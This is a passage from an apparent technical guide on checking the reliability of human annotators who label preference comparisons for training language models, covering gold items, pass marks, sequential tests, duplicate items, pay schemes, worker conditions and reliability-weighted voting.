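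The most familiar method is to have several trusted people label candidate items independently and to keep only the ones they agree on. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether language models apply a user's stored preferences only when appropriate, had three annotators label each item without seeing the researchers' labels, and kept only unanimous items. It dropped cases such as an unusual formatting style in formal writing, which some annotators might find readable and others inappropriate.

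Unanimity among three people does not reliably show that an item has a clear answer. If 70% of careful people prefer A, three of them will all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and that share of such contestable items would pass as gold. With five people, the share falls to 17%.

When annotators give ratings, a project can accept a range of answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) counted a rating as accurate if it fell between the lowest and highest of three expert ratings. This allows for honest differences, but it makes the items experts disagree on most the easiest to pass, because their ranges are the widest.

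Potato can also turn ordinary items into gold items when enough annotators agree, for example when three are unanimous. It does not grade those annotators on the item, since they would pass automatically. It also ignores labels from software, because tools that share a reference database make the same mistakes and could add them to the answer key. Biases that people share, such as a preference for long answers, raise the same concern, because the gold items would then penalize annotators who don't share them.

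A project can create a pair with a clear winner by damaging a good answer. Islam and Song (2026) did this in *PLAYLISTEVAL* to test AI judges on questions about 100-hour video collections, but the method also suits human annotators. A language model rewrote each correct answer into four wrong ones with increasingly severe errors, keeping the length, tone and structure the same, and recorded what it had changed. They rejected a set if two other models could both work out the intended order from the text alone, or if a third could not do so with the video. People who judged 152 of the resulting pairs agreed with the intended order 93% of the time. The other 7% could be due to annotators' mistakes or to damage that did not make the answer clearly worse.

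Creating the worse answer by deliberately damaging a good one lets the project control how the two differ. The project can make the worse answer longer, friendlier or better formatted to catch annotators who judge by appearance. But the damage has to make the answer worse, as a wrong date does in an answer about a treaty. Removing a polite opening is a poor choice because some readers may consider it an improvement.

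For mathematics and code, a project can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and confirm the difference by calculation or by running the program, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's opinion. The checks have to be thorough, because some of the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed every test that evaluators wrote. A correct answer can also come with an unintelligible explanation, and an annotator asked to reward helpfulness might reasonably prefer the incorrect one. Either the guidelines must put correctness first or both answers must be equally clear. *Skywork-Reward-V2* sped up work on its objective items by having a language model judge each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. This takes less effort than calculating the result or running the program, but the model's judgment can be wrong.

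Liu and colleagues let a reward model choose the gold. The model estimates the probability P̂ that people prefer answer A to answer B, and the program calculates how far this is from an even split:

$$c = \left|\hat{P}(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The program calculates c for every comparison and selects those with the highest values, up to the number the project needs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two answers with equal scores have a P̂ of 0.5 and a c of 0. A score gap of one point gives a P̂ of 0.73 and a c of 0.23, and a gap of four points gives 0.98 and 0.48. P̂ depends only on the gap, so the program selects the pairs with the widest score gaps. These pairs come from the project's own data, so they look like the other comparisons the annotator sees.

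To test the rule, the researchers ran a 27-billion-parameter reward model on six datasets and looked at the 10% of comparisons with the highest c. On most of the datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label in more than 90% of these comparisons. This high agreement comes partly from the choice of data. GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, so matches there are matches between two models' judgments. For PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. If agreement on a dataset is 90% and the reward model is wrong in half of the mismatches, one gold item in 20 would have the wrong answer.

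| Source of the answer | Main advantage | Main weakness | Can it expose a shared bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Works in any subject | Slow, and experts may share a taste | Only if the experts do not have it |
| Deliberately damaged answer | The project controls what differs | The damage may look artificial or not matter | Yes, if the worse answer has the appealing feature |
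| Checkable mathematics or code | The key does not depend on opinion | Covers few subjects | Yes, if the wrong answer has the appealing feature |
| Selection by a reward model | Cheap, and looks like ordinary work | Copies the model's errors | Rarely |

### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues also compared realistic gold items with openly instructed checks. They hired 90 annotators on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, and asked each to choose the safer answer in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were gold items. For 45 annotators, these were the two comparisons in the test set with the highest c. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons, but with a sentence added to the prompt to tell them that the item was an attention check and which response to select.

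Annotators who got both gold items right earned a bonus worth half their base payment. In the task description, the researchers mentioned the bonus and said that the attention check looked similar to the other questions. They then measured annotators' accuracy on the remaining seven comparisons, using the dataset's existing labels as the answer key.

| Type of gold item | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
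|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Failing a realistic item was therefore a somewhat better sign of poor work elsewhere, but the evidence is weak. With seven comparisons per person, a single mistake lowers a score by 14 points, so even the wider gap amounts to less than one comparison. Chance alone would move an individual score by about 11 points, so if ten of the 45 people in each condition failed, each gap would have a standard error of about 4 points. The 4.1-point difference between the two gaps would then have a standard error of nearly 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

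With only two gold items, an annotator who clicks at random also has a one-in-four chance of passing both, so the groups that passed probably include some guessers. The groups that failed cannot consist mainly of guessers, because a mixture of three quarters people who are right 92.2% of the time and one quarter guessers would average about 82%, close to the 81.1% that the researchers measured. Dismissing everyone who failed a realistic item would probably have removed more good annotators than bad ones.

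The instructed items also had a flaw. One prompt asked how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad. In the version printed in the paper, the added sentence tells annotators to select the response that explains how. Someone who compared the answers carefully but overlooked that sentence would pick the safer one and fail. This may partly explain why people who failed the instructed checks did fairly well on the other comparisons.

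The seven ordinary comparisons were also clear cases, because the researchers kept only those for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore shows how well gold predicts accuracy on easy safety questions, but not on close pairs or specialist subjects. The paper suggests that realistic gold also influences how annotators behave, but the experiment had no comparison group without gold.

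### When gold items mislead

Choosing the most certain comparisons makes sense for catching carelessness but works badly for measuring skill. Another model in the same paper shows why. It has the same form as Daniels-Koch and Freedman's formula, in which a number β multiplies the score gap. When the gap is ten points, an annotator with a β of 1 picks the better answer almost every time, and one with a β of 0.5 does so 99.3% of the time. When the gap is two points, they are right 88% and 73% of the time. The gold items in the Prolific experiment had an estimated probability above 0.9999, which corresponds to a gap of more than nine points. Items this easy will catch someone who clicks at random, but a diligent annotator who knows nothing about tax law can pass them and still mislabel comparisons about tax.

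A project that wants to measure skill needs gold items of varying difficulty. Islam and Song could pair any two of their five versions of an answer, and pairs were harder when the versions differed less in severity. Two weak AI judges became steadily more accurate as that difference grew. For human annotators, an easy item might contrast a correct answer with one that is wrong throughout, and a hard item might contain a single wrong detail. Potato has a field for recording the difficulty of each gold item, so the project can analyze results on easy and hard items separately. An annotator who passes the easy items and fails the hard ones is probably attentive but not skilled enough for the hard ones. Similar failure rates on both suggest carelessness. Hard items need a particularly reliable key, so checkable or deliberately damaged answers are usually safer than a vote.

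An item that every annotator passes does not help tell them apart. The attention checks in *Play Favorites* were answers written to deserve a low rating, and annotators in the final dataset averaged over 97% accuracy on them. This is partly because the project had removed annotators who failed repeatedly, but among those who remained, the checks can have caught little more than occasional slips. Islam and Song dropped every pair that both of their weak judges got right. A project can do something similar after a trial batch by dropping most of the items that even its weakest annotators pass. It should keep a few, because a new annotator who clicks at random would still fail each one half the time.

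Wrong gold answers lower the scores of accurate annotators. If one key in ten is wrong, an annotator who is right 95% of the time will score only 86%, while a random clicker still scores 50%. Specialists will probably lose the most, because they are the most likely to notice a defect that whoever wrote the key missed. Ambiguity can also go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues describe the ordinary comparisons in their experiment as relatively clear, but in one of them the user asks how to shame a political opponent during a debate, and both answers explain how.

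Someone should review every gold item that good annotators fail. To find these items, the project scores each annotator on all the other gold items, then checks how the best annotators did on the one left out. Potato lists the items that annotators miss most often, but that list can only be a starting point because annotators also miss hard items whose keys are correct. An item may have a wrong key if strong annotators miss it at least as often as weak ones. After the reviewer corrects or deletes such an item, the project has to rescore everyone who saw it.

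A wrong answer key does more harm when annotators get immediate feedback. Le and colleagues explained each mistake to the worker straight away, which is a good way to teach people who skipped the instructions. But if the key is wrong, conscientious annotators will learn the error and repeat it in their ordinary labels. By default, Potato records the results without telling the annotator.

Gold chosen by a reward model also rewards annotators for sharing that model's biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to add features such as jargon, vagueness, extra length or flattery, and compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered version. The models deviated from human judgement by more than 50% on vagueness and jargon, substantially on length and flattery, and by only about 15% on structured formatting.

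The selection rule makes such a bias hard to notice. Suppose a reward model adds points for jargon. This widens the score gap when the better answer has more jargon and narrows it when the better answer is plainer, so pairs of the first kind rank higher. The gold set will then contain few items that could catch an annotator who always picks the answer with more jargon. If the project trains its next reward model on labels from annotators who passed, that model may learn the same bias.

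Liu and colleagues suggest using the reward model to find candidates and having human experts filter them. The experts should label the candidates without seeing the model's choice, because people who see a proposed answer tend to accept it. The annotators of *BenchPreS* likewise worked without seeing the researchers' labels. Filtering removes bad items but cannot add items that the model ranked too low to be candidates. The project has to write some of those itself, for example by pairing a short, correct answer with a long, vague one.

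Even a good gold set becomes less reliable over time. Le and colleagues point out that returning workers can learn the gold items through repeated exposure, and they used items for their experiment that had never appeared on a crowdsourcing platform. In earlier runs of the same task, about 80% of the answers had been "matching", so some workers may have expected that to be the usual answer. Guidelines also change, as they did during *HelpSteer2*, and a gold answer written under the old rules may no longer be correct.

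Regular replacement solves these problems but makes annotators harder to compare. If this month's items are harder, the annotators who get them will look worse than last month's group. A similar problem arises in Potato, which promotes some items to gold during annotation, so annotators who arrive at different times are graded on different items. Potato therefore also reports each annotator's score on a fixed set that everyone shares. A project that replaces only part of its gold at a time can likewise report a separate score on the items it keeps.

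## How many test items to use, where to set the pass mark and how to pay

Once a project has its gold items, it has to decide how many to show each annotator, what score counts as a pass and how the score affects pay. Luck complicates these decisions, because even a careful annotator misses a few good items, and someone who guesses gets about half the items right.

### Ten items or twenty

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu et al.) uses η (eta) for the share of comparisons that an annotator judges carefully rather than guessing, which was θ in the formula for gold items. On items that careful people get right 95% of the time, someone who is careful half the time is right 72.5% of the time, as before. The binomial distribution gives each annotator's chance of reaching a pass mark, provided that missing one item doesn't make missing another more likely.

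| Pass mark | Always careful | Careful on 80% | Careful on half | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10 | 98.8% | 85% | 45% | 5.5% |
| 9 in 10 | 91.4% | 58% | 19% | 1.1% |
| 17 in 20 | 98.4% | 70% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 98 in 107 | 95.8% | 5.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A pass mark of 8 in 10 stops most guessers and fails only about 1% of careful annotators, but it lets through nearly half of those who guess on every second comparison (the "half-careful" annotators). In a pool of 80 careful annotators, ten half-careful ones and ten guessers, raising the mark to 9 in 10 would remove three more bad annotators but also six more careful ones. Using 20 test items with a pass mark of 17 would remove three or four more bad annotators than 8 in 10 does, and almost no more careful ones.

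The right pass mark also depends on how hard it is to replace annotators. A lower mark may make sense when qualified people such as tax lawyers are scarce, even if a few weak ones stay on the project. The mark can be higher when there is a long queue of applicants, because good annotators who fail can be replaced.

Of annotators who guess on one comparison in five, 70% pass even the 20-item test. Screening them out may not be worth the effort, because they get only 10% of the labels wrong on pairs with an obvious answer, and Gao and colleagues found that random errors at that rate did little harm. Twenty items are enough to keep out guessers and most half-careful annotators. A project needs a hundred or more items only if it wants to rank its better annotators or pay them by score.

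Repeated testing also increases the risk of dismissing careful annotators by chance. If a project applies the 8-in-10 test every week and dismisses anyone who fails, it will lose about 26% of its careful annotators this way within half a year. Letting those who fail try again on ten new items protects careful annotators, but it also raises a half-careful annotator's chance of passing from 45% to 70%. It is better to add the new results to the old ones and judge the total, because this uses all the evidence.

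These figures also hold only if misses are independent. An annotator who has misread one guideline may miss every item that depends on it, so a ten-item test with three such items can fail someone over a single misunderstanding. In their later paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold items and warn that a smaller set leaves the system open to attack by annotators.

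### Stopping early

A fixed-length test gives an obvious guesser as many items as a doubtful case. Sequential testing checks the evidence after every item and stops once it is strong enough to decide. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Suppose the project wants to tell annotators who are always careful, and get 95% of test items right, from those who are careful half the time and get 72.5% right. Starting from even odds, the project multiplies the odds that an annotator is always careful by 1.31 (0.95/0.725) after each right answer and divides them by 5.5 (0.275/0.05) after each wrong one. It stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, which keeps both error rates at about 5% or below. Eleven right answers in a row are enough to pass, and two misses among the first three items are enough to fail.

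This sequential test needs about 16 items on average for a careful annotator, 12 for a half-careful one and 5 for a guesser. A fixed test with the same maximum error rates needs 26 items for every annotator and a pass mark of 23. If one comparison in ten is gold, the sequential test removes the typical guesser after about 50 comparisons instead of 260.

The test can run for a long time when an annotator's care lies between the two levels, so the project should set a maximum number of items. It should also restart the count periodically, since annotators may tire after they pass. Because two items can be enough to fail someone, someone should check the answer keys for those items before acting on the result.

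### Expert spot checks and duplicate items

Gold items take work to prepare. Two common alternatives are having an expert relabel a random sample of the annotator's comparisons and using duplicate items. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu et al., first released in February 2025 and since revised) compares these methods mathematically.

For spot checks, p is again the share of careful people who prefer answer A, and p_e is the probability that the expert prefers it. The researchers define

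$$c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is 1 when everyone, including the expert, is certain of the same answer. It is 0 when careful people or the expert are evenly split, and negative when the expert leans against the majority. With c̄ as the average of c over all comparisons, the annotator and the expert agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree with expert}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

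For duplicate items, δ (delta) measures how much a careful annotator's choices waver. Two careful labels on the same comparison differ with probability δ/2, and a guess matches the other label half the time, so

$$P(\text{agree with self}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With a δ of 0.1, an annotator who is always careful matches their own earlier label 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons matches it 86% of the time. These are the same probabilities as for the gold items above, which careful people get right 95% of the time, so a duplicate measures care equally well. It requires one extra label and no answer key.

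The number of items needed to tell two annotators apart depends on how far apart their agreement rates are. If the rates are q₁ and q₀ and the project accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, a normal approximation gives

$$n \approx \left(1.645\;\frac{\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)} + \sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}{q_1 - q_0}\right)^2$$

| Method | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful on 80% | Items needed |
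|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | about 107 |
| Duplicates, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64.4% | about 1,900 |
| Expert, c̄ = 0.46 | 73% | 68.4% | about 1,060 |
| Expert, c̄ = 0.3 | 65% | 62% | about 2,800 |

A c̄ of 0.3 is realistic for preference data. It means that a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 65% of the time, slightly more often than Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers. The third row uses 73%, the rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on summaries. Even if careful annotators agreed with the expert that often, the expert would have to check more than a thousand comparisons per annotator.

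The paper's own estimate is lower. Liu and colleagues calculated that any test would need at least 100 to 500 samples to separate careful from less careful annotators on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A fourth dataset, from Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These are best-case figures, calculated from preference probabilities that were mostly estimated by models, rather than measured in a trial with annotators. They assume that the tester knows how careful people would split on every comparison and can therefore give more weight to the clear ones. An ordinary spot check counts every agreement equally, even on pairs where agreement is nearly a matter of chance.

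Even the best case is expensive. The researchers imagine an annotator who labels 1,000 comparisons a week. If an expert has to inspect a few hundred of them, the company could instead pay the expert to do the labelling, but would then need a way to assess the expert. Spot checks are more useful for learning why someone's labels look strange. An expert who reads 20 of the labels may notice that the annotator has misunderstood what counts as a refusal, which a score alone would not reveal.

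The case for duplicates depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues use 0.02 in their main simulations of pay and argue that a committed annotator should be consistent over time. But the ten participants who judged the same pairs again after three days repeated their choice only 68% of the time. If they were careful both times, δ was 0.64, a value at which duplicates lose most of their advantage. Duplicates work well if people split on close pairs because each has a firm but different taste, and badly if they split because nobody has a firm taste.

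A high δ can also make a careful annotator look careless. An agreement rate of 86% could come from someone who guesses on one comparison in five, or from someone who is always careful but has a δ of 0.28. The project can reduce this confusion by duplicating only fairly clear pairs. It should also leave enough time between the two showings, since an annotator who remembers guessing A may choose A again.

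### Consistently wrong

The formula for duplicates includes η and δ but not which answer is better. An annotator who has misread the instructions and almost always picks the worse answer will match their earlier labels about 95% of the time but score about 5% on gold items.

Annotators who follow a simple rule can be more consistent than careful ones. When a pair is repeated with the answers in the same positions, someone who always clicks the left answer will match their earlier label every time. Swapping the positions the second time reduces this annotator's agreement to zero, but it does not catch someone who always picks the longer answer.

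Liu and colleagues' model includes only annotators who judge carefully or choose at random, so it leaves out those who consistently use a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. This omission matters more when pay depends on the result. If annotators learn that consistent labels earn a bonus, the shortcut is the easiest way to get it. Duplicates are therefore safer for diagnosing problems than for setting pay, while gold items in which the longer answer is worse can be used for both.

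### A bonus or pay in proportion to the score

Liu and colleagues analyse pay as a contract between a company that cannot see η and an annotator who chooses it. The annotator weighs the effort of taking care against the expected pay. The researchers compare a binary contract, which pays a fixed bonus to everyone who reaches the pass mark, with a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the average score.

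They measure each contract by its shortfall, which is how much worse off the company is than if it could observe η directly. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and to 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 to 400 items cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its previous size with a bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate. These rates describe how fast the shortfall falls, not how large it is, so a well-chosen bonus could still do better when few items are checked.

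The bonus falls behind because annotators adjust their effort to the pass mark. Suppose the mark is 80 out of 100 gold items. An annotator who is careful on 80% of comparisons has about a 96% chance of reaching it, so being careful on the rest would add only four percentage points to the chance of a bonus. If the test has 400 items and a mark of 320, the same annotator passes more than 99.9% of the time, and would still have a 98% chance if careful on just 75% of comparisons. More items measure care more precisely, but they also let the annotator aim closer to the mark without much risk. Liu and colleagues, in their later paper, describe annotators reducing their effort until it approaches the boundary of the rejection region.

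Under proportional pay, workers who would comfortably clear a pass mark still earn more by taking more care. With the gold items from the first example, each extra ten percentage points of care raises the expected score by 4.5 points, and the extra pay is the same whether the worker starts at 60% or 90%. But guessers also earn half of the variable pay. A project can fix this by starting the variable part at a score of 50%, or by using a modest pass mark to remove guessers and paying everyone who remains in proportion to their score.

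One of several assumptions that favour proportional pay here is that annotators can adjust their care in small steps. According to earlier work by Frick and colleagues, which the paper discusses, a bonus is the better contract if annotators can choose only among a few distinct levels of effort, because the shortfall then shrinks exponentially towards zero as the number of checked items grows. An annotator who decides each morning whether to read the answers or just click through them fits that description better than one who aims for 75%.

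Annotators also can't aim for the pass mark unless they know what it is, and many do not. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity announced by the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), covers 160 data workers in the United States, including search raters and AI trainers. Only 14% said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. The respondents were recruited through social media and worker networks, so this figure may not hold for data workers in general. An unclear mark makes it harder for annotators to do just enough to pass, but it also makes it harder for them to see what they would gain by taking more care.

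Finally, the result depends on annotators disliking risk. If they care only about average earnings, proportional pay achieves the ideal result with a single checked item, because good and bad luck cancel out over time. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) consider it reasonable to assume this of crowdworkers, who do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon settle near the average. That argument works for tasks worth a few cents but is much weaker for a monthly bonus or a test that decides whether someone keeps the job, especially as a quarter of the workers in the union's survey relied on public assistance.

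### Double or nothing

Both contracts reward a lucky guess. Shah and Zhou wanted annotators to skip questions they were unsure about, and looked for a payment rule that would make skipping worthwhile. Their rule has a confidence threshold T, set by the project, and a maximum payment M. If the annotator gets none of the hidden gold items wrong and skips S of them, the payment is

$$\text{pay} = M \cdot T^{S}$$

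A single wrong answer on a gold item reduces the payment to zero. Suppose there are three gold items, the maximum payment M is 80 cents and the confidence threshold T is 0.75. The annotator in effect starts with about 34 cents, and each right answer multiplies this by 4/3, to 45, 60 and finally 80 cents. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer gains on average by giving it, because 0.9 × 4/3 is 1.2. Someone who is 65% sure should skip, because 0.65 × 4/3 is about 0.87, an average loss. With two possible answers, T has to be above 0.5, since even a blind guess has a 50% chance of being right.

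A guesser who answers every question earns 80 cents one time in eight, or 10 cents on average. An additive rule that also encourages honest skipping would pay a third of the maximum for each right answer, 20 cents for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. Under this rule, the same guesser would average 40 cents.

Shah and Zhou prove that a single mistake must reduce an annotator's pay to zero under one mild requirement, which is that annotators earn the minimum when all their attempted gold answers are wrong. To make people skip exactly when their confidence is below T, the pay for skipping an item must equal T times the pay for getting it right plus (1 − T) times the pay for getting it wrong. Someone who gets one item wrong and skips the rest earns nothing under the requirement. If this person answers another item instead of skipping it, the weighted average of the two possible payments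 must equal the pay for skipping, which is zero. Since neither payment can be negative, both are zero. Repeating the argument for each remaining item shows that one mistake always reduces the payment to zero.

Withholding the whole variable payment after one wrong answer on a gold item is harsh on honest annotators. Someone who is 95% sure of every answer, and is right 95% of the time, has a 14% chance of losing that payment with three gold items, 40% with ten and 64% with 20. One wrong answer key would also cost every accurate annotator their whole variable payment. The rule therefore works best as a small bonus on top of a fixed wage, with only a few well-checked gold items. Shah and Zhou also paid a fixed amount in their own MTurk trials.

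Those trials covered nine tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription. For each task, 35 workers used the ordinary interface with a fixed payment per right answer, 35 could skip questions and earned the multiplicative bonus, and 35 could skip, also stated how confident they were, and earned a matching version of the bonus. Under the new rules, workers made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted, and total spending stayed about the same or fell. In the five multiple-choice tasks, the researchers combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote. The skip option usually lowered the error rate of the combined answers too, often by half or more, even though it left fewer answers to combine.

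The researchers call these results preliminary because workers who see an unfamiliar pay rule for only a few minutes may not work out the best response to it. The trials also changed the interface and the pay at the same time, so some of the improvement may have come from the "I'm not sure" button rather than the pay rule.

The rule is also harder to apply to preference labels. Shah and Zhou's questions each had one correct answer, such as whether a picture shows the Golden Gate Bridge, but an annotator comparing two good answers may be unsure because the pair is close. If everyone skips close pairs, the dataset will contain only easy ones. The rule works better for comparisons with a checkable answer, where a skipped item can go to someone who knows the subject. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to pass on specialized AI answers for which they lacked the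 expertise, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead.

### Paying by agreement with other annotators

Gold items cover only a small part of the work, and many comparisons have no answer that could serve as gold. Peer prediction instead pays annotators according to how their labels relate to those of other annotators. If a project paid for agreement alone, annotators could all earn the maximum by always choosing the left answer. Many schemes therefore compare how often annotators' labels match on the same item with how often they match on unrelated items.

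Suppose two annotators each pick the better answer 90% of the time, and the better answer appears equally often on the left and right. They choose the same side on 82% of shared comparisons (0.9² + 0.1²), but only 50% of the time when one annotator's label is matched with the other's label on a different comparison. Their score is the difference, 32 percentage points. A guesser scores zero on average. Two annotators who always click on the left also score zero, because they agree 100% of the time on both shared and different comparisons.

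*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a bonus-and-penalty payment designed for comparisons. Each annotator has to judge only one pair. The method assumes a form of transitivity, namely that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly. Under this assumption, Chen and colleagues prove that honest labelling is each annotator's best choice as long as the others are honest, and that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. Experiments on two real datasets support the theory.

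Such guarantees cover only the strategies in the model, and annotators may find others. Suppose everybody in the earlier example picks the longer answer, which is on the left half the time. They agree on 100% of shared comparisons and 50% of unrelated ones, so they score 50 points, while careful judges earn 32. They could do this without conspiring, because anyone can see which answer is longer without effort. A project that pays by peer prediction therefore still needs some gold items on which the common shortcut gives the wrong answer.

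The scores also cause trouble when a project uses them to award an ordinary bonus. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) points out that the usual schemes maximize an honest annotator's average score, which is enough if every extra point is worth the same. But if the top tenth of annotators get a bonus, a dishonest strategy with a lower average and more variation might give a better chance of winning it. Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger condition, that an honest annotator must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to exceed any given score. They found that no existing scheme naturally meets this condition without strong assumptions, and they designed one that does so for labels with two options.

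Another common assumption is that everyone starts from the same beliefs about how likely each answer is to be good. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this the biggest barrier to practical use. It shows that a large and diverse pool can make up for differing beliefs, but it applies the method to scoring and training language models. With paid annotators, the risk is that an honest person with unusual tastes will agree less often with others, earn less as a result, and may start to label as the majority would.

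### After a failed test

When an annotator fails a test, the project should look at their mistakes. If the mistakes cluster in one subject, the annotator can keep working on others. If they all involve one guideline, explaining it may be enough. If the mistakes are spread over easy items in every subject, the annotator is probably not reading the items, and the project should stop sending them work.

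Whether to delete the labels an annotator gave before failing is a separate decision. If the annotator was guessing on every pair, the labels are worthless and should be deleted. But an annotator who is careful half the time and guesses otherwise is still right on 75% of clear pairs, so deleting all of their labels would discard useful information.

Withholding pay for completed work is harder to justify. The 17-in-20 test fails 1.6% of fully careful annotators through bad luck, and they would lose their wages along with the guessers. A company that keeps the labels without paying for them also profits whenever it fails a good annotator, so it has little reason to correct a faulty test. Companies can avoid both problems by paying a base rate for all completed work and putting only a bonus at risk, and they can still dismiss people who repeatedly fail.

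Workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe very different conditions. Of these workers, 53% received no pay for taking qualification tests and 26% received none for training. Nearly a third had been suspended, and 88% of those earned nothing during the suspension. One former worker for the vendor Outlier was suspended for "violating community guidelines" and got what seemed to be an automated reply. Three months later, a manager the worker knew got the worker's account restored. Another worker described a colleague who lost access to nearly $1,000 in earnings and got his account back only after two years.

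Some of the targets also appear to be out of reach. A worker in Texas said that her employer, GlobalLogic, expected 97% accuracy, although the guidelines didn't cover many of the AI answers she had to rate. If careful workers get each item right 95% of the time, only 26% of them would score 97 or more on a 100-item test. Project managers can do this calculation before they announce a target. The survey does not describe how GlobalLogic measures accuracy.

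Krista Pawloski, who works on MTurk, said that platforms justify their silence about suspensions as a defence against scammers. Companies do have one good reason to limit feedback. Annotators talk to each other, so revealing which gold item someone missed makes that item useless. But a project can publish the pass mark, tell each annotator their score by subject, and explain mistakes on items it is about to retire. This would help the worker who told the researchers that nobody could improve without knowing why work had been rejected.

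Appeals also protect the project against wrong answer keys. If one key in ten is wrong, the 8-in-10 test fails 15% of careful annotators instead of 1%. An appeal makes someone check the disputed item, and if the key is wrong, the project can correct it and reinstate everyone who then passes.

An appeal can correct a faulty judgement only if the person handling it looks at the item. A former Outlier worker with business expertise recalled that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their answers. The worker said managers often avoided the work of handling an appeal accurately and instead told people to raise their average by producing more good work. That may raise one person's score, but the faulty judgement stays in the records. Secrecy can also prevent people outside the company from learning about such problems. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report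 from the German development agency on data work in Asia and Africa, found that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm or seeking a remedy.

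## Estimating each annotator's reliability from overlapping labels

A gold item or a duplicate tests one annotator at a time. When several annotators label the same comparison, the project can also combine their labels into one answer and measure how often each annotator disagrees with it. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, which counts everyone equally and so works well only when annotators are about equally reliable.

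### The best weight for a known reliability

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. If three annotators have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and make their errors independently, the majority is right when the best annotator is right and at least one of the others agrees (0.9 × 0.84), or when the best annotator is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36). The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best annotator.

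A better rule follows from the odds. Before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be the better answer. An annotator with reliability p chooses A with probability p if A is better and 1 − p if B is better. A label for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a label for B divides them by the same number. If errors are independent, the project can multiply these factors together, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Each vote gets the weight

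$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the answer with the larger total is more likely to be right. No other voting rule is right more often, which Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, explain.

In the example, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker annotators cannot outvote the best one, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. At least six annotators with a reliability of 0.6 would have to agree to overrule one with 0.9. An annotator who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other answer.

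Weighting votes by annotator reliability often produces the same label as a majority vote. With three annotators, the result can differ only if one annotator's weight exceeds the other two combined. For reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the best annotator's log-odds weight is 2.20 and the other two total 2.77, so the majority vote is optimal. When only two annotators label an item and they disagree, there is no majority, and the weighted vote takes the more reliable annotator's label.

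### How far to trust a weight from gold items

A project has to estimate p, and a handful of gold items gives only a rough estimate. An annotator who gets 7 of 10 right has an estimated reliability of 0.7 and a weight of 0.85. But the 95% interval for reliability runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the weight could be anywhere from −0.4 to 2.1. At the low end, the vote should count slightly for the opposite answer, and at the high end, almost as much as the vote of the best annotator above. A perfect score gives an estimate of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, which lets one annotator overrule any number of others.

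The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when there are fewer items behind it. The project adds α imaginary right answers and β imaginary wrong ones to everyone's record. For an annotator with k right answers on m gold items, the weight becomes

$$\hat{w} = \log\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}$$

Berend and Kontorovich prove that this weight is optimal if reliabilities in the pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. If annotators average 80%, a project might add eight right answers and two wrong ones:

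| Gold score | Raw reliability | Raw weight | Shrunken reliability | Shrunken weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | Infinite | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The right number of imaginary answers depends on how much annotators' reliabilities really differ. Ten suits a pool whose reliabilities have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. In such a pool, scores on ten gold items would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, because chance adds as much variance as the real differences do. A project that treats the whole spread of scores as real differences will shrink its estimates too little.

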